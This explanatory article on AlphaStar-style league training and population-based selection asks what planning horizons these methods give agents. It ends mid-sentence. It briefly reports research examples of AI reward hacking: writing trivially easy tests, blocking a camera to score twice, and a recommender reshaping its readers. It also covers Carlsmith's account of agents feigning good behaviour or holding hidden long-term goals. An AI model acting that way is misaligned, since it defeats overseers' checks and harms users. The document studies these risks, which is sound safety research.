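# League training and population-based selection: what horizon do they give the agents they produce?

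## Episodes, copies and lineages

League training and population-based training produce an AI agent by training many agents at once. Each agent learns from its own games, while a slower procedure for the whole group copies some agents, resets others or arranges who plays whom. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, and researchers have used population-based training on Atari games, small StarCraft tasks and simulated robots. An agent's reward usually covers a single match, but the slower procedure works on families of agents that last for thousands of matches. It might therefore favour behaviour that loses a little now but helps the family later, depending on details that differ between systems.

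### From one match to a family tree

An agent that plays StarCraft is a neural network whose play depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays a match, wins or loses, and a learning rule then shifts the weights so that the moves that went with winning become more likely. The match is an *episode*, the stretch of experience over which training sums one agent's reward. The learning rule that updates one agent's weights from its own episodes is the *inner loop*.

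For an action at step t, the usual rule gives credit for the rewards that follow, and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … up to the end of the episode.

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a reward a hundred steps away about 37% of its full weight, while γ = 0 gives no weight to rewards after r(t). A *myopic learner* updates only on rewards from the present step or episode, so whether a learner is myopic depends on which unit is meant. A StarCraft agent trained on the sum of rewards to the end of the match can learn to build up an economy before it attacks, but its update doesn't include rewards from the next match.

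In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on a memory design for agents, nine agents trained in parallel for 30,000 episodes each. Each agent was then compared with another chosen at random, using a statistical test on their last 3,000 episodes. If the other agent was reliably better, its weights replaced the agent's own. This is an example of an *outer loop*, a procedure that copies, resets, freezes or re-tunes whole agents, or picks their opponents. The score it compares is the agents' *fitness*, and the amount of training between two comparisons is the *selection interval*, here 30,000 episodes.

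The rewards from the first 27,000 of those episodes did not count toward the fitness score and affected it only by changing the agent's weights. An agent that lost most of its early games could therefore score higher than one that won steadily, if it learned more from them.

The nine-agent experiment adapted population-based training (PBT), in which weak members of a population periodically copy the weights and settings of strong ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. In its game experiments, an agent's fitness was its reward over the last ten episodes, and each agent was compared with others every 1 to 10 million steps.

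Copying links agents into *lineages*. A lineage is an agent together with the earlier and later versions connected to it by inherited weights, settings or code. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full family tree of two of their runs, and in both, every agent in the final population descended from the same initial agent. They attribute this partly to the copying rule. Each agent copies from a single other agent, so the number of initial agents with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. Several large branches lasted a long time before one took over.

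### Why anyone would want a short-sighted learner

The argument for leaving future rewards out of an agent's training objective is that many undesirable strategies bring reward only later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readership easier to predict, for instance by driving some readers away. Changing the readership improves only future predictions, so updates based only on the current prediction do not reinforce that strategy.

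*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with myopic training. In one task, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the later reward as well as its own, and the model drifted towards tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Myopic training used the same two rewards but credited each step only with its own. The myopically trained model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate, thorough set of tests.

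In a small grid world, the same team could gradually lengthen the sum of rewards. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would see the box and end the episode. As the sum covered more future steps, the agent became more likely to learn to block the camera first and then push in two boxes. These settings are deliberately simple. The programming task has only two steps, and the team prompted the model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve. The results establish the mechanism but leave open how much it matters in practice.

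*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, points out that the person who rewards a myopic agent must work out which present actions will turn out well and catch the long-term harm. Farquhar and colleagues give this job to an overseer, who rewards an action for how useful it looks for the future without waiting for the outcome. They accept that such an agent would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled top Go players before it proved brilliant, and they do not recommend the method for present systems.

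All of this concerns the inner loop. Setting γ to zero before putting a learner into a population fixes the horizon of the learner's own training, but not that of selection on the population.

### What "horizon" can mean

A *horizon* is how far ahead consequences can lie and still affect what a training process reinforces or keeps. When training has two loops, each has its own horizon. People also speak of a third horizon, that of the finished agent.

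The *reward horizon* is how far ahead the inner loop sums rewards. It is a single step when γ = 0, and at most one match for a typical StarCraft agent.

The *selection horizon* is the span of training that the outer loop's comparison covers. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) refer to this in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* when they write that the frequency of comparisons "controls the optimization horizon". In their standard setting, the outer loop compares agents every million steps, and an agent's rank does not depend on how it might have performed with more training.

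The *agent's foresight* is how far ahead the trained agent looks when it acts.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, describes a toy case in which a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the designers keep whichever does best in the hundredth game. The selection horizon is a hundred games, although the reward horizon is only one. If an agent could give up reward in earlier games to do better in the last, Carlsmith expects at least some selection pressure to do so. He distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit that designers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actually penalises a model for neglecting consequences. An outer loop that selects between agents can make the incentivized episode longer than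 a match even if the reward stays the same.

An agent can look further ahead than either kind of training horizon. Carlsmith imagines a model that is trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes and acquires the goal of collecting them over all time. The two goals may earn the same reward within the ten minutes, in which case training would put no direct pressure on the model to drop the longer-term one. Farquhar and colleagues also say that myopically trained agents can have policies that work over longer spans. They compare these agents with language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and still write coherent paragraphs. But Carlsmith notes that the standard design of language models lets later tokens affect how training shapes the processing of earlier ones. Their reward horizon was therefore probably never a single token, which weakens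 the comparison.

An agent's foresight can also be much shorter than the selection horizon. For example, a lineage might flourish because its members keep trying odd openings, and they can have that habit without any representation of the lineage or the next match.

### When a costly trait can spread

Each StarCraft match starts afresh, so an agent cannot save minerals in one match and spend them in the next. Most of what carries over between matches is the agent's weights and settings. The most natural example of a trait that worsens results now and improves them later is therefore a habit of experimenting. An agent that tries unfamiliar openings loses matches it could have won, but its later versions play more openings well. In other cases the environment also persists, as the recommender's readership does, and an agent can give up some reward now to improve its surroundings for later.

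For the outer loop to spread such a trait, three conditions have to hold.

1. Copies inherit the trait. If a StarCraft agent experiments because of one of its settings, and the copying procedure transfers only its weights, its descendants will lack the habit.
2. The later benefit reaches the carrier's own lineage more than its rivals. If every agent learns from one shared store of recorded matches, the experimenter bears the losses alone while its rivals learn the new openings equally well.
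3. The benefit arrives before the comparison that decides copying. An opening that starts to win after two million steps comes too late for an agent whose weights a rival's replaced after one million.

Systems that look alike can differ in what their agents inherit. In *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, an agent copied another agent's weights but kept its own settings. Jaderberg and colleagues copied both. In DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the child also inherited its parent's set of training tasks. That project allowed no copying for the first 500 million steps, then checked for it every 100 million. A habit that depends on the training tasks could persist in that project's lineages and vanish from the others.

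The condition about rivals can be used to block the effect. Krueger and colleagues moved their learners between parallel copies of the environment, a technique they call *context swapping*. The later benefit of an action then goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next, which raises a competitor's fitness and lowers the relative fitness of the learner that accepted the initial loss. In their simplest tests, this removed most of the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

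In those same tests, Krueger and colleagues found that shorter selection intervals produced more of the behaviour that sacrificed present reward, even though longer intervals give a benefit more time to arrive. The benefit in their set-up came on the next step, so almost any interval was long enough to include it, and frequent comparisons gave the outer loop more opportunities to act. Some of the behaviour appeared even when agents were compared after every step, an interval too short to include the benefit. They suggest that an agent which cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit, so that cooperation and high reward occur together at the moment of comparison.

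A benefit that arrives too late for one comparison may still count at a later one. Under a rule that overwrites only the bottom fifth of the population, an agent keeps training even if its experiments drop it to the middle of the ranking. The timing condition rules out only experiments that hurt performance enough to end the agent's lineage before the benefit arrives.

### Choosing agents and choosing opponents

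PBT selects agents by their present score, but an outer loop could select them by their descendants' scores instead. If agent A wins 60% of its matches but its descendants never get past 62%, while agent B wins 55% but has descendants that reach 75%, PBT would favour A. Comparing *clades* (an agent and all its descendants) would favour B, but requires producing and testing enough descendants to reveal the difference. Evolutionary biologists make a related distinction. Barnett's *Evolving evolvability via lineage selection* contrasts the properties that let lineages succeed over long spans with the performance of individuals in their current environment.

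Selecting agents by their present scores and selecting them by their descendants' scores are both selection among lineages, because under either rule the chosen agent leaves more descendants than the rest. Selection on present scores alone produced the family trees with a single founder. A present score includes a late benefit only after it arrives, but descendants' scores can count in favor of an ancestor that never received the benefit itself.

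AlphaStar's league stores frozen copies of its agents, called *players*. *Prioritized fictitious self-play* (PFSP) picks opponents from among them with a probability that depends on how often the learner beats each one. A player picked a thousand times influences another agent's training each time but gains no descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a similar distinction in biology between "germ-line" replicators, which can found an indefinitely long line of copies, and "dead-end" replicators, which cannot. A frozen player is a dead-end replicator unless a learner restarts from its weights.

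The choice of opponents still affects what agents learn, because it determines the matches from which the inner loop takes its rewards. An agent may even face frozen earlier versions of itself, so its past play can make later matches harder. But even then, only the inner loop reinforces behavior, and it does so one match at a time. If a trait loses the current match but makes later opponents easier, PFSP on its own gives that trait no advantage, because it has no copying step that would turn later wins into more descendants.

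## AlphaStar's league: main agents, exploiters and resets

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019. The January version beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0. The October version played anonymously on the game's official server and reached Grandmaster, the highest rank for human players. Both versions trained in a league. New agents in the January league branched off from existing ones, whereas no agent in the October league took over another's training, and nine of its twelve learning agents were subject to resets that erased everything they had learned in the league.

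### Twelve agents and their common start

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, four for each race. Each race had one *main agent*, which DeepMind intended for final use, one *main exploiter*, which trained to beat the main agents, and two *league exploiters*, which trained to find weaknesses common to the whole league. All twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days, and at the end the main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

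Before the league began, DeepMind trained one network per race to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games, then refined it on 16,000 games that strong players won. These *supervised agents* ranked above 84% of human players. Every league agent started with the weights of its race's supervised agent, so all lineages within a race descend from the same network.

The reward, given at the end of the match, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A match lasts about ten minutes and an agent acts every 370 milliseconds on average, so it makes roughly 1,600 decisions. A discount factor of 0.99 would have reduced the weight of a win to about one ten-millionth at the first decision, but the learning rule does not discount the reward, so a win counts in full throughout the match. The reward horizon is therefore the length of one match.

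Besides rewarding wins, the learning rule penalised an agent when its action probabilities drifted away from those of the supervised agent, so this ancestor influenced the main agents throughout training. In some matches the main agents also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first buildings and units) from a human game. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data on an agent's rating, using the Elo scale known from chess. An agent trained without any human data reached 149. Starting from the supervised weights brought the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for drifting raised it to 1,400, and adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540.

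### How the league picks opponents

The simplest way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which it plays against its own latest version. The agent learns fast but can cycle through the same strategies. It learns a second strategy that beats its first, then a third that beats the second, and may then return to the first, having forgotten how to counter it. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this by drawing opponents evenly from all the agent's past versions. In StarCraft, this wastes many matches on old versions that the agent beats almost every time.

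PFSP, the prioritised form, weights the draw by results. If x is the learner's win rate against a player, the chance of meeting player B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where the sum runs over all the candidate players C. A player that the learner always beats has a weight of zero and drops out of the draw. The exponent p can be any positive number, and a larger one concentrates the matches on the hardest opponents. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation of the league, squares the weights, which corresponds to p = 2.

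Suppose the league holds three players, and the learner beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of matches. With p = 2 their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the second row below. The third row uses another weighting from the AlphaStar league, f(x) = x(1 − x), which gives the most weight to opponents of about the learner's own strength.

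| Share of matches | Learner wins 90% | Learner wins 50% | Learner wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

PFSP differs more from an even draw as the league grows. If a main agent wins 90% of its matches against 99 players but only 20% against the 100th, an even draw gives the 100th player 1% of the matches, while PFSP with p = 2 gives it 39%. Vinyals and colleagues chose the rule because a main agent should be able to beat everyone, and an agent with a high average win rate can still lose reliably to one strategy.

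A main agent played 50% of its matches using PFSP against all past players and 35% in self-play. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and against old main players it could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, it used those matches for self-play too.

Vinyals and colleagues' smaller experiment compared ways of choosing opponents when only main agents train. It used one map and only Protoss players, and stopped after 10 billion steps. The last column shows the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it beat least often, averaged over training.

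| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone comes within 21 points of the mixture, but the last column shows that it loses more often than it wins against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding PFSP increases strength only slightly here but prevents most of this forgetting.

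### How long a lineage lasts

From time to time, each learning agent adds a new frozen player to the league. The learner then either continues training or resets its weights to those of the supervised agent. The three roles follow different rules.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | Adds a player | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Self-play, PFSP, forgotten players and past exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Carries on |
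| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents or their past versions | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always resets |
| League exploiter | 6 | PFSP against all past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Resets with 25% probability |

Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second. At that speed, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours and 4 billion take about 22. A main exploiter therefore keeps its weights for at most about 22 hours.

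After each training period of up to 11 hours, a league exploiter has a one in four chance of being reset. On average it lasts four periods, or just under two days if every period runs to the time limit. A quarter of league exploiters are reset after the first period, while about one in eighteen still have not been reset after ten. A main agent's lineage lasts the whole 44 days, or about 95 periods of 11 hours.

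The number of players in the league can be used to check these estimates. If every exploiter ran to its time limit, each main agent and each league exploiter would add 95 players in 44 days and each main exploiter would add 47, for a total of about 1,000. This should be a minimum, because an exploiter that reaches 70% early adds its player sooner. Vinyals and colleagues report "almost 900", so the learners must have averaged somewhat less than 50,000 steps a second.

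A second figure in the article is consistent with this. A main agent's fortieth player dates from day 20, which is an average of one every 12 hours. At that rate the minimum falls to about 920, close to the reported total, so most exploiters probably trained until time ran out rather than finishing early.

The learner went through each recorded match twice, and the timing of the fortieth player also shows that both passes counted towards the 2 billion steps. If only new steps had counted, the interval would have been 22 hours, and the fortieth player would not have appeared until day 37.

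Even the shortest of these intervals, 2 billion steps, covers about 1.2 million matches at 1,600 decisions a match. Each match counts twice, so the number of different matches is about 600,000.

### What an exploiter earns its reward for

DeepMind added exploiters to make the main agents stronger. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the October version, compares exploiters to friends a StarCraft player might practise with. These friends look for flaws in the player's game so that he can correct them, rather than trying to beat every possible opponent.

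An exploiter earns the same +1 or −1 for a match whether or not the main agent improves, and only the choice of opponents makes the exploiter a specialist. One main exploiter might find a quick early attack that the main agent has forgotten how to stop, while another finds that the main agent cannot defend against aircraft. The main agent can fix the first problem with a small adjustment, but to fix the second it has to learn a new part of the game, which will help it against many other opponents. The second exploiter has done far more for the main agent, but both earn +1 for each win. The inner loop will strengthen whichever attack is easier to find when starting from the supervised agent.

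Helping the main agent worsens an exploiter's later results, because its attack wins less often once the main agent has learned to stop it. If the exploiter's reward covered thousands of matches, it could gain by using its best attack sparingly, so that the main agent got little practice against it. But the reward covers one match at a time, so holding back would just lose the exploiter a match. This short reward horizon suits the designers' purpose, because the inner loop pushes the exploiter to use its strongest attack immediately.

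The 70% rule also treats success in an unusual way. A main exploiter that beats all three main agents after five hours resets after five hours, while one that never gets there keeps its weights for 22. In most evolutionary algorithms, good results earn an agent more descendants. Here they end its training, and the frozen copy that it leaves behind does the useful work as a sparring partner. The rule makes sense if the aim is a supply of varied attacks. As a way of breeding better exploiters it would be perverse. (Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, later gave exploiters explicit goals to make them better at spotting weaknesses.)

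### Whether the exploiters helped

The smaller experiment also compared leagues with and without exploiters. The last column, *relative population performance*, scores whole leagues by the expected result when two leagues play each other and each uses the mixture of its players that is hardest for the other to exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
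| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger and the league much harder to exploit. However, Vinyals and colleagues rated the main agents against a fixed set of opponents that included 20 early league exploiters from the full run. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters had already met opponents of that type, which may have inflated its rating. The set also contained 17 agents that had learned particular human strategies in training without exploiters, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole 284-point gain. The experiment was also short, at ten billion steps, which is five of a main agent's intervals, or two to three days of the 44-day full run.

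In the full run, main exploiters performed worse as training went on. Each started from the supervised weights and could train for at most 4 billion steps, so exploiters in the last week were no less prepared than those in the first. The main agents had changed, and Vinyals and colleagues conclude that they had become more robust. Frequent resets make the comparison fair, because an exploiter that carried on from week to week would have become more skilled itself.

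Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's players, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, and around 200 consisted only of main agents. Part of that gap arises because only about 260 of the 900 players were main agents, which allows some 3 million possible trios of main agents and 118 million trios with at least one exploiter. Roughly one in 15,000 main-agent trios formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 trios that included an exploiter.

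After this correction, the two groups still differ by a factor of several hundred, which is consistent with how differently they develop. Each exploiter is a new specialist that may beat a strong main agent and lose to a weak one. Successive main agents belong to one continuous lineage, and newer ones consistently beat older ones. DeepMind wanted the league to produce this kind of steady improvement without cycling.

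### What happens to a trait that pays off later

Vinyals and colleagues describe a good example of a trait that hurts an agent at first and helps it later. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them, and will lose more matches. It might win more than before if it persisted, but the inner loop responds only to the losses and steers it back to ground units. The question is whether the outer loop could preserve the habit of building aircraft long enough for the agent to learn to use them well.

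A main exploiter gains nothing from practice that would help it only after its next reset. Suppose it practises with aircraft for 20 hours, losing most of its matches, and would begin to beat the main agents after 30. At 22 hours its weights are reset to those of the supervised agent. The league keeps a frozen copy of the half-trained exploiter, but that copy learns nothing further and no learner starts from it. Even if the benefit arrived in time, the exploiter would reach a 70% win rate, add its player to the league and reset, so in either case its successor would start without what it had learned.

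A league exploiter might get its 30 hours, since three out of four carry on after each period. But resets are random and ignore results. An exploiter that experiments has the same 75% chance of continuing as one that plays safe, so the reset doesn't select for or against experimenting. No other agent ever takes over a league exploiter's weights either, so a trait that hurts results could survive in one exploiter for a while but couldn't spread to the other five.

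The main agents trained for 44 days without resetting, but no process selected among them over that period. Selection needs at least two candidates for a place, and each race had only one main agent. DeepMind tested that agent at the end, however it had turned out. If it had picked up a habit that made it lose matches, the inner loop would have weakened the habit from the first day, and no comparison with another main agent could have preserved it.

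The designers instead solved the aircraft problem with incentives built into training. The supervised agents had learned from people how to build and use every unit in the game. A penalty for drifting away from those agents preserved these skills, human build orders kept the main agents practising them, and the learning rule included a standard bonus for varied actions. These incentives work within each match and can offset the losses that experimenting causes, so the agents didn't have to evolve a tendency to experiment.

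People did some selection of training recipes. They compared whole runs with and without human data, or with and without exploiters, by their results after 10 billion steps. A setting that makes agents lose early matches and win later ones does well in this kind of comparison. The horizon of this selection is much longer than a match, but it selects the method DeepMind uses in the next run, and no agent's weights carry over to that run.

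None of this would hold if the league also copied strong agents over weak ones, as PBT does. Vinyals and colleagues describe no such step, and no procedure that adjusts agents' settings according to their results. They say the three roles differ only in their opponents, when they add a player and how likely they are to reset. DI-engine follows the same design. Its "mutate" function does nothing to a main agent and can only restore an exploiter to the supervised weights. The code also records which learner each frozen player came from, and uses this to find suitable opponents, such as past versions of a particular main agent. DI-engine is an independent reimplementation, so it can't prove what DeepMind ran, but it does show that the published rules make a complete league without any copying between agents.

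### The January version

The January version of AlphaStar selected more on lineages, though it is hard to say how much more. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced that version, describes a league that ran for 14 days, played only Protoss on a single map and produced some 600 competitors. At each iteration, new competitors branched off from existing ones, starting with everything their parents had learned, and the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents. One competitor could have several descendants that were still learning while another had none, which the October rules do not allow.

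Unequal numbers of descendants count as selection only if they depend on some trait of the parents. DeepMind's announcement doesn't specify how competitors were chosen for branching. If DeepMind chose them at random, some lineages grew by luck. If it branched strong competitors more often, selection favoured lineages that were winning when they were branched, and the selection interval was one iteration.

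Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, take the second view and go further. They specialise in evolutionary computation, the design of algorithms modelled on natural selection, and they wrote before DeepMind published its full account. In their reading, AlphaStar used PBT, with copies of winning agents replacing losing ones. They call this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

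DeepMind presents the league as a development of population-based methods, which gives this reading some support. But its announcement describes branching and freezing, and doesn't mention overwriting. The difference matters for traits whose benefits come late. Overwriting ends the loser's lineage immediately, while freezing keeps a competitor available, so a later branch could in principle resume from an agent whose experiments had only begun to help. Whether the league ever did this depends on the unpublished branching rule.

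The January version certainly used selection at the end of the fortnight, when DeepMind drew its final agents from the league's *Nash distribution*, the mixture of competitors that is hardest to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture is one third each of rock, paper and scissors. A competitor that others beat in every respect gets no weight, but one with modest average results can get some if it beats opponents that the rest of the mixture is weak against. The newest competitors in this league had the most weight.

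The draw resembles Carlsmith's toy case, in which designers keep whichever agent does best in the hundredth game. The Nash distribution depends on how competitors fare against each other at the end, so a lineage that lost heavily in the first week and recovered in the second isn't penalized for its bad start. In that sense the selection horizon was up to 14 days. But the draw happened only once, and the chosen agents played professionals and left no descendants in the league. A single selection can pick out an existing agent that does well late, but it can't build up that tendency over many generations, as repeated selection could.

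Vinyals and colleagues computed Nash distributions for the October league as well, but only to study its progress. The fortieth main player is a typical example. It belonged to the distribution from day 20 until newer agents had completely overtaken it five days later. The distributions had no effect on which agents trained or which ones DeepMind put on the server.

The January announcement also reports that competitors favoured risky surprise attacks early in training, then gave them up for strategies such as building extra workers, which weakens a player at first but makes the economy stronger later. The ordinary win/loss reward is enough to explain this apparent patience, because the early weakness and the later benefit both fall within a single match. Selection may also have contributed, if lineages of reckless attackers died out, but the announcement offers no way to separate that from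 learning.

Of the January league's features, its adjustable objectives had the most potential to preserve a trait that makes agents lose. Each competitor had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have to beat a range of opponents and build more of a certain unit. The league could change these objectives and other settings during training. If a competitor earns reward for building a unit that loses it matches, the inner loop will preserve the habit. An outer loop that passed such objectives on to the descendants of successful competitors, as PBT did in DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiments, could spread a habit that the win/loss reward alone would have eliminated. DeepMind confirms that the objectives changed during training but doesn't explain what triggered the changes or whether new branches inherited the objectives.

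The October league did not allow this, because its extra rewards for human build orders followed a fixed scheme that no agent's results could change. According to DeepMind, the league also started only from supervised agents, whereas earlier work had used agents from past experiments. Some lineages in the earlier work may therefore have been older than the league they played in, but no October lineage had been in its league for more than 44 days.

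## Later leagues that changed what exploiters inherit and are paid for

AlphaStar reset its main exploiters to the supervised agent about once a day, and they then had to catch up with main agents that were never reset. DeepMind had the computing power for this, but later teams with smaller budgets found that reset exploiters fell too far behind, so they changed the exploiters' starting weights, their reward, or both.

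### When restarting costs too much

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a StarCraft II league that Tencent trained for 57 days on 144 GPUs. Its agents played only Zerg on one map. AlphaStar's league as a whole generated game steps about 73 times faster.

The team first tried AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. An exploiter needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as in AlphaStar's league, which left the league with too few players. Exploiters trained for shorter periods were too weak, and the problem grew as the main agent improved. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

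Tencent's supervised model was also weaker than AlphaStar's, which had reached Diamond rank on the official server. It often lost to players ranked Platinum, one level below Diamond. Han and colleagues suspect this was because the network was smaller and the set of human games narrower. An exploiter restarted from a weak supervised model has a wide gap to close from the start of the run.

Tencent responded by introducing new exploiters. The team first trained its supervised model further on six groups of human games separately, each built around one unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Exploiters could then start from the six specialised models this produced.

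| Exploiter | Weights at the start of each period |
|---|---|
| Specific | One of the six specialised supervised models |
| Evolutionary | The stored evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the current main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary | A stored adaptive exploiter that wins 20–50% against the current main agent and has no descendants yet; if there is none, a supervised model |

A specific exploiter still loses everything it learned when it resets, but it starts closer to a particular strategy, and a penalty for drifting keeps it close. The two evolutionary types can build on what earlier exploiters learned. The reward horizon remains one match despite these changes.

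### Frozen players that gain descendants

Under the evolutionary rules, a new exploiter can start from a frozen exploiter's weights, so a frozen exploiter can start a lineage, which was impossible in AlphaStar's October league. Choosing which player to restart from is also a form of selection, with win rate against the main agent as fitness.

The league measures that win rate against the *current* main agent, which may have trained against the stored player for days. Suppose one evolutionary exploiter's win rate falls from 75% to 30% in the two days after the league stores it, while another's falls from 60% to 55%. The next evolutionary exploiter starts from the one at 55%. Selection can therefore favour attacks that still work after the main agent has had time to adapt, although no exploiter is rewarded for this. The newest players have an advantage because the main agent has not yet trained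 against them.

The adaptive rule works differently, as an example from Han and colleagues shows. Model 1 wins between 20% and 50% of its matches, so model 2 starts from its weights. Model 2 ends its period above 50%, outside the permitted range, and model 1 has already been used as a starting point, so model 3 starts from a supervised model. The main agent keeps training, with model 2 among its possible opponents, and model 2's win rate falls to 48%. Model 3's win rate is 40%, so model 4 starts from model 2, whose win rate is closest to 50%.

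Model 2's lineage continued because its target learned from losing to it. An exploiter in training still gets less reward when the main agent learns to stop its attack, but under this rule the same learning can bring a stored exploiter back into use. If the stored exploiter's win rate drops below 20%, however, its branch ends unless the main agent later forgets its defence.

An exploiter that spends its period learning to use aircraft and finishes with a 30% win rate has better prospects here than in AlphaStar's league. The evolutionary rule drops it if any stored rival wins more often. The adaptive rule may return to it once the branches nearer 50% have descendants, but this has to happen fairly soon because the main agent improves while the frozen copy learns nothing. The adaptive rule also allows a temporary loss, but it doesn't favour experimenting, because an exploiter that reached 30%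 by playing safe has the same chance of being chosen.

Han and colleagues chose the adaptive rule for all eight exploiters in their full run. They had found that evolutionary exploiters with short periods filled the league with strong players of similar style, which disrupted the main agent's training. Six of the eight started from the specialised models and two from the general one. Together they produced 452 players in 57 days, or about one a day each. The rules allowed periods of up to a day, so most exploiters probably ran to the limit.

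These exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters had fallen behind. However, the two leagues were very different, and Han and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the full run without inheritance. In their controlled tests, which lasted a week each, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but the league as a whole only slightly harder to exploit. Han and colleagues explain that the main agent was still weak in the first week, so adaptive exploiters quickly passed 50% and went back to their supervised models. The tests are therefore better evidence for varied starting points than for long lineages.

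The main agent won 35 of 36 matches against human players. It beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, though neither specialised in Zerg, the race they had to play. It also beat two Grandmasters who did play Zerg, 7–0 and 4–1. Unlike AlphaStar's October version, the agent did not have to move a camera around the map to act.

### Restarting from the main agent, with a goal

Huang and colleagues, another Tencent team, trained ROA-Star, a league for Protoss, on a single map for 50 days. They also rebuilt AlphaStar's league for comparison and saw its exploiters gradually lose their ability to beat the main agent. They thought this happened because a restarted exploiter has to search the whole space of strategies for a weakness, and weaknesses become rarer.

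ROA-Star narrows the search by giving most exploiters a goal. The goal is a summary of one human game, including the first 20 buildings and units. The exploiter gets extra reward for following it and keeps the same goal until its next reset. The league stores 193 such goals and tracks how well the main agent does with each.

- *Exploitative exploiters* receive goals with which the main agent wins most often, and start from the main agent's latest weights. They look for mistakes in the details of its play, such as how it controls units in a fight.
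- *Explorative exploiters* receive goals that the main agent follows badly, and start from the supervised model. They look for whole strategies that it has neglected.

At each reset an exploiter has a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 50% chance of becoming explorative. Otherwise it trains without a goal, as in AlphaStar.

AlphaStar's build-order reward compares the whole target list with what the agent built. Huang and colleagues found that exploiters could get much of this reward by producing the common units and skipping the few that made the strategy work. Explorative exploiters instead get reward for each correct item up to their first mistake, and an extra term in the learning rule pushes them towards the item they missed. In tests on six neglected strategies, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never learned to produce the last item after completing the others, while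 those trained with the new reward did so in 50% to 80% of cases.

This helps with strategies that lose until an agent has learned them, such as using aircraft, because the exploiter can earn reward for building unfamiliar units even in a match it loses. But the outer loop draws the next goal from the main agent's record, regardless of what the last exploiter achieved, and no later exploiter inherits that exploiter's weights after a reset, so the loop doesn't select for persistence.

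An exploitative exploiter does inherit from the main agent's long lineage. If the main agent learned a better defence from an earlier exploiter's attack, the next exploitative exploiter starts with that skill. As in AlphaStar's league, the earlier exploiter is only harmed by the main agent's improvement, and its reward horizon is still one match.

The number of stored players roughly indicates how well the exploiters did. A main exploiter resets after 400 million steps, about ten hours at ROA-Star's speed, or earlier if it beats the main agent in over 70% of games. The league's one main exploiter produced 113 players in about 44 billion steps, or one per 390 million. It must almost always have reached the step limit, so even with a goal it rarely dominated the main agent. Huang and colleagues make the more modest claim that the league always contained evenly matched opponents.

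ROA-Star also gives every agent a model of its opponent. StarCraft hides whatever a player's own units and buildings can't see. Before the league began, the team trained a network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden units, its research and where it had put key buildings. The agents receive this network's summary as an input. If H(t) is the prediction error at time t, then every 30 seconds an agent earns

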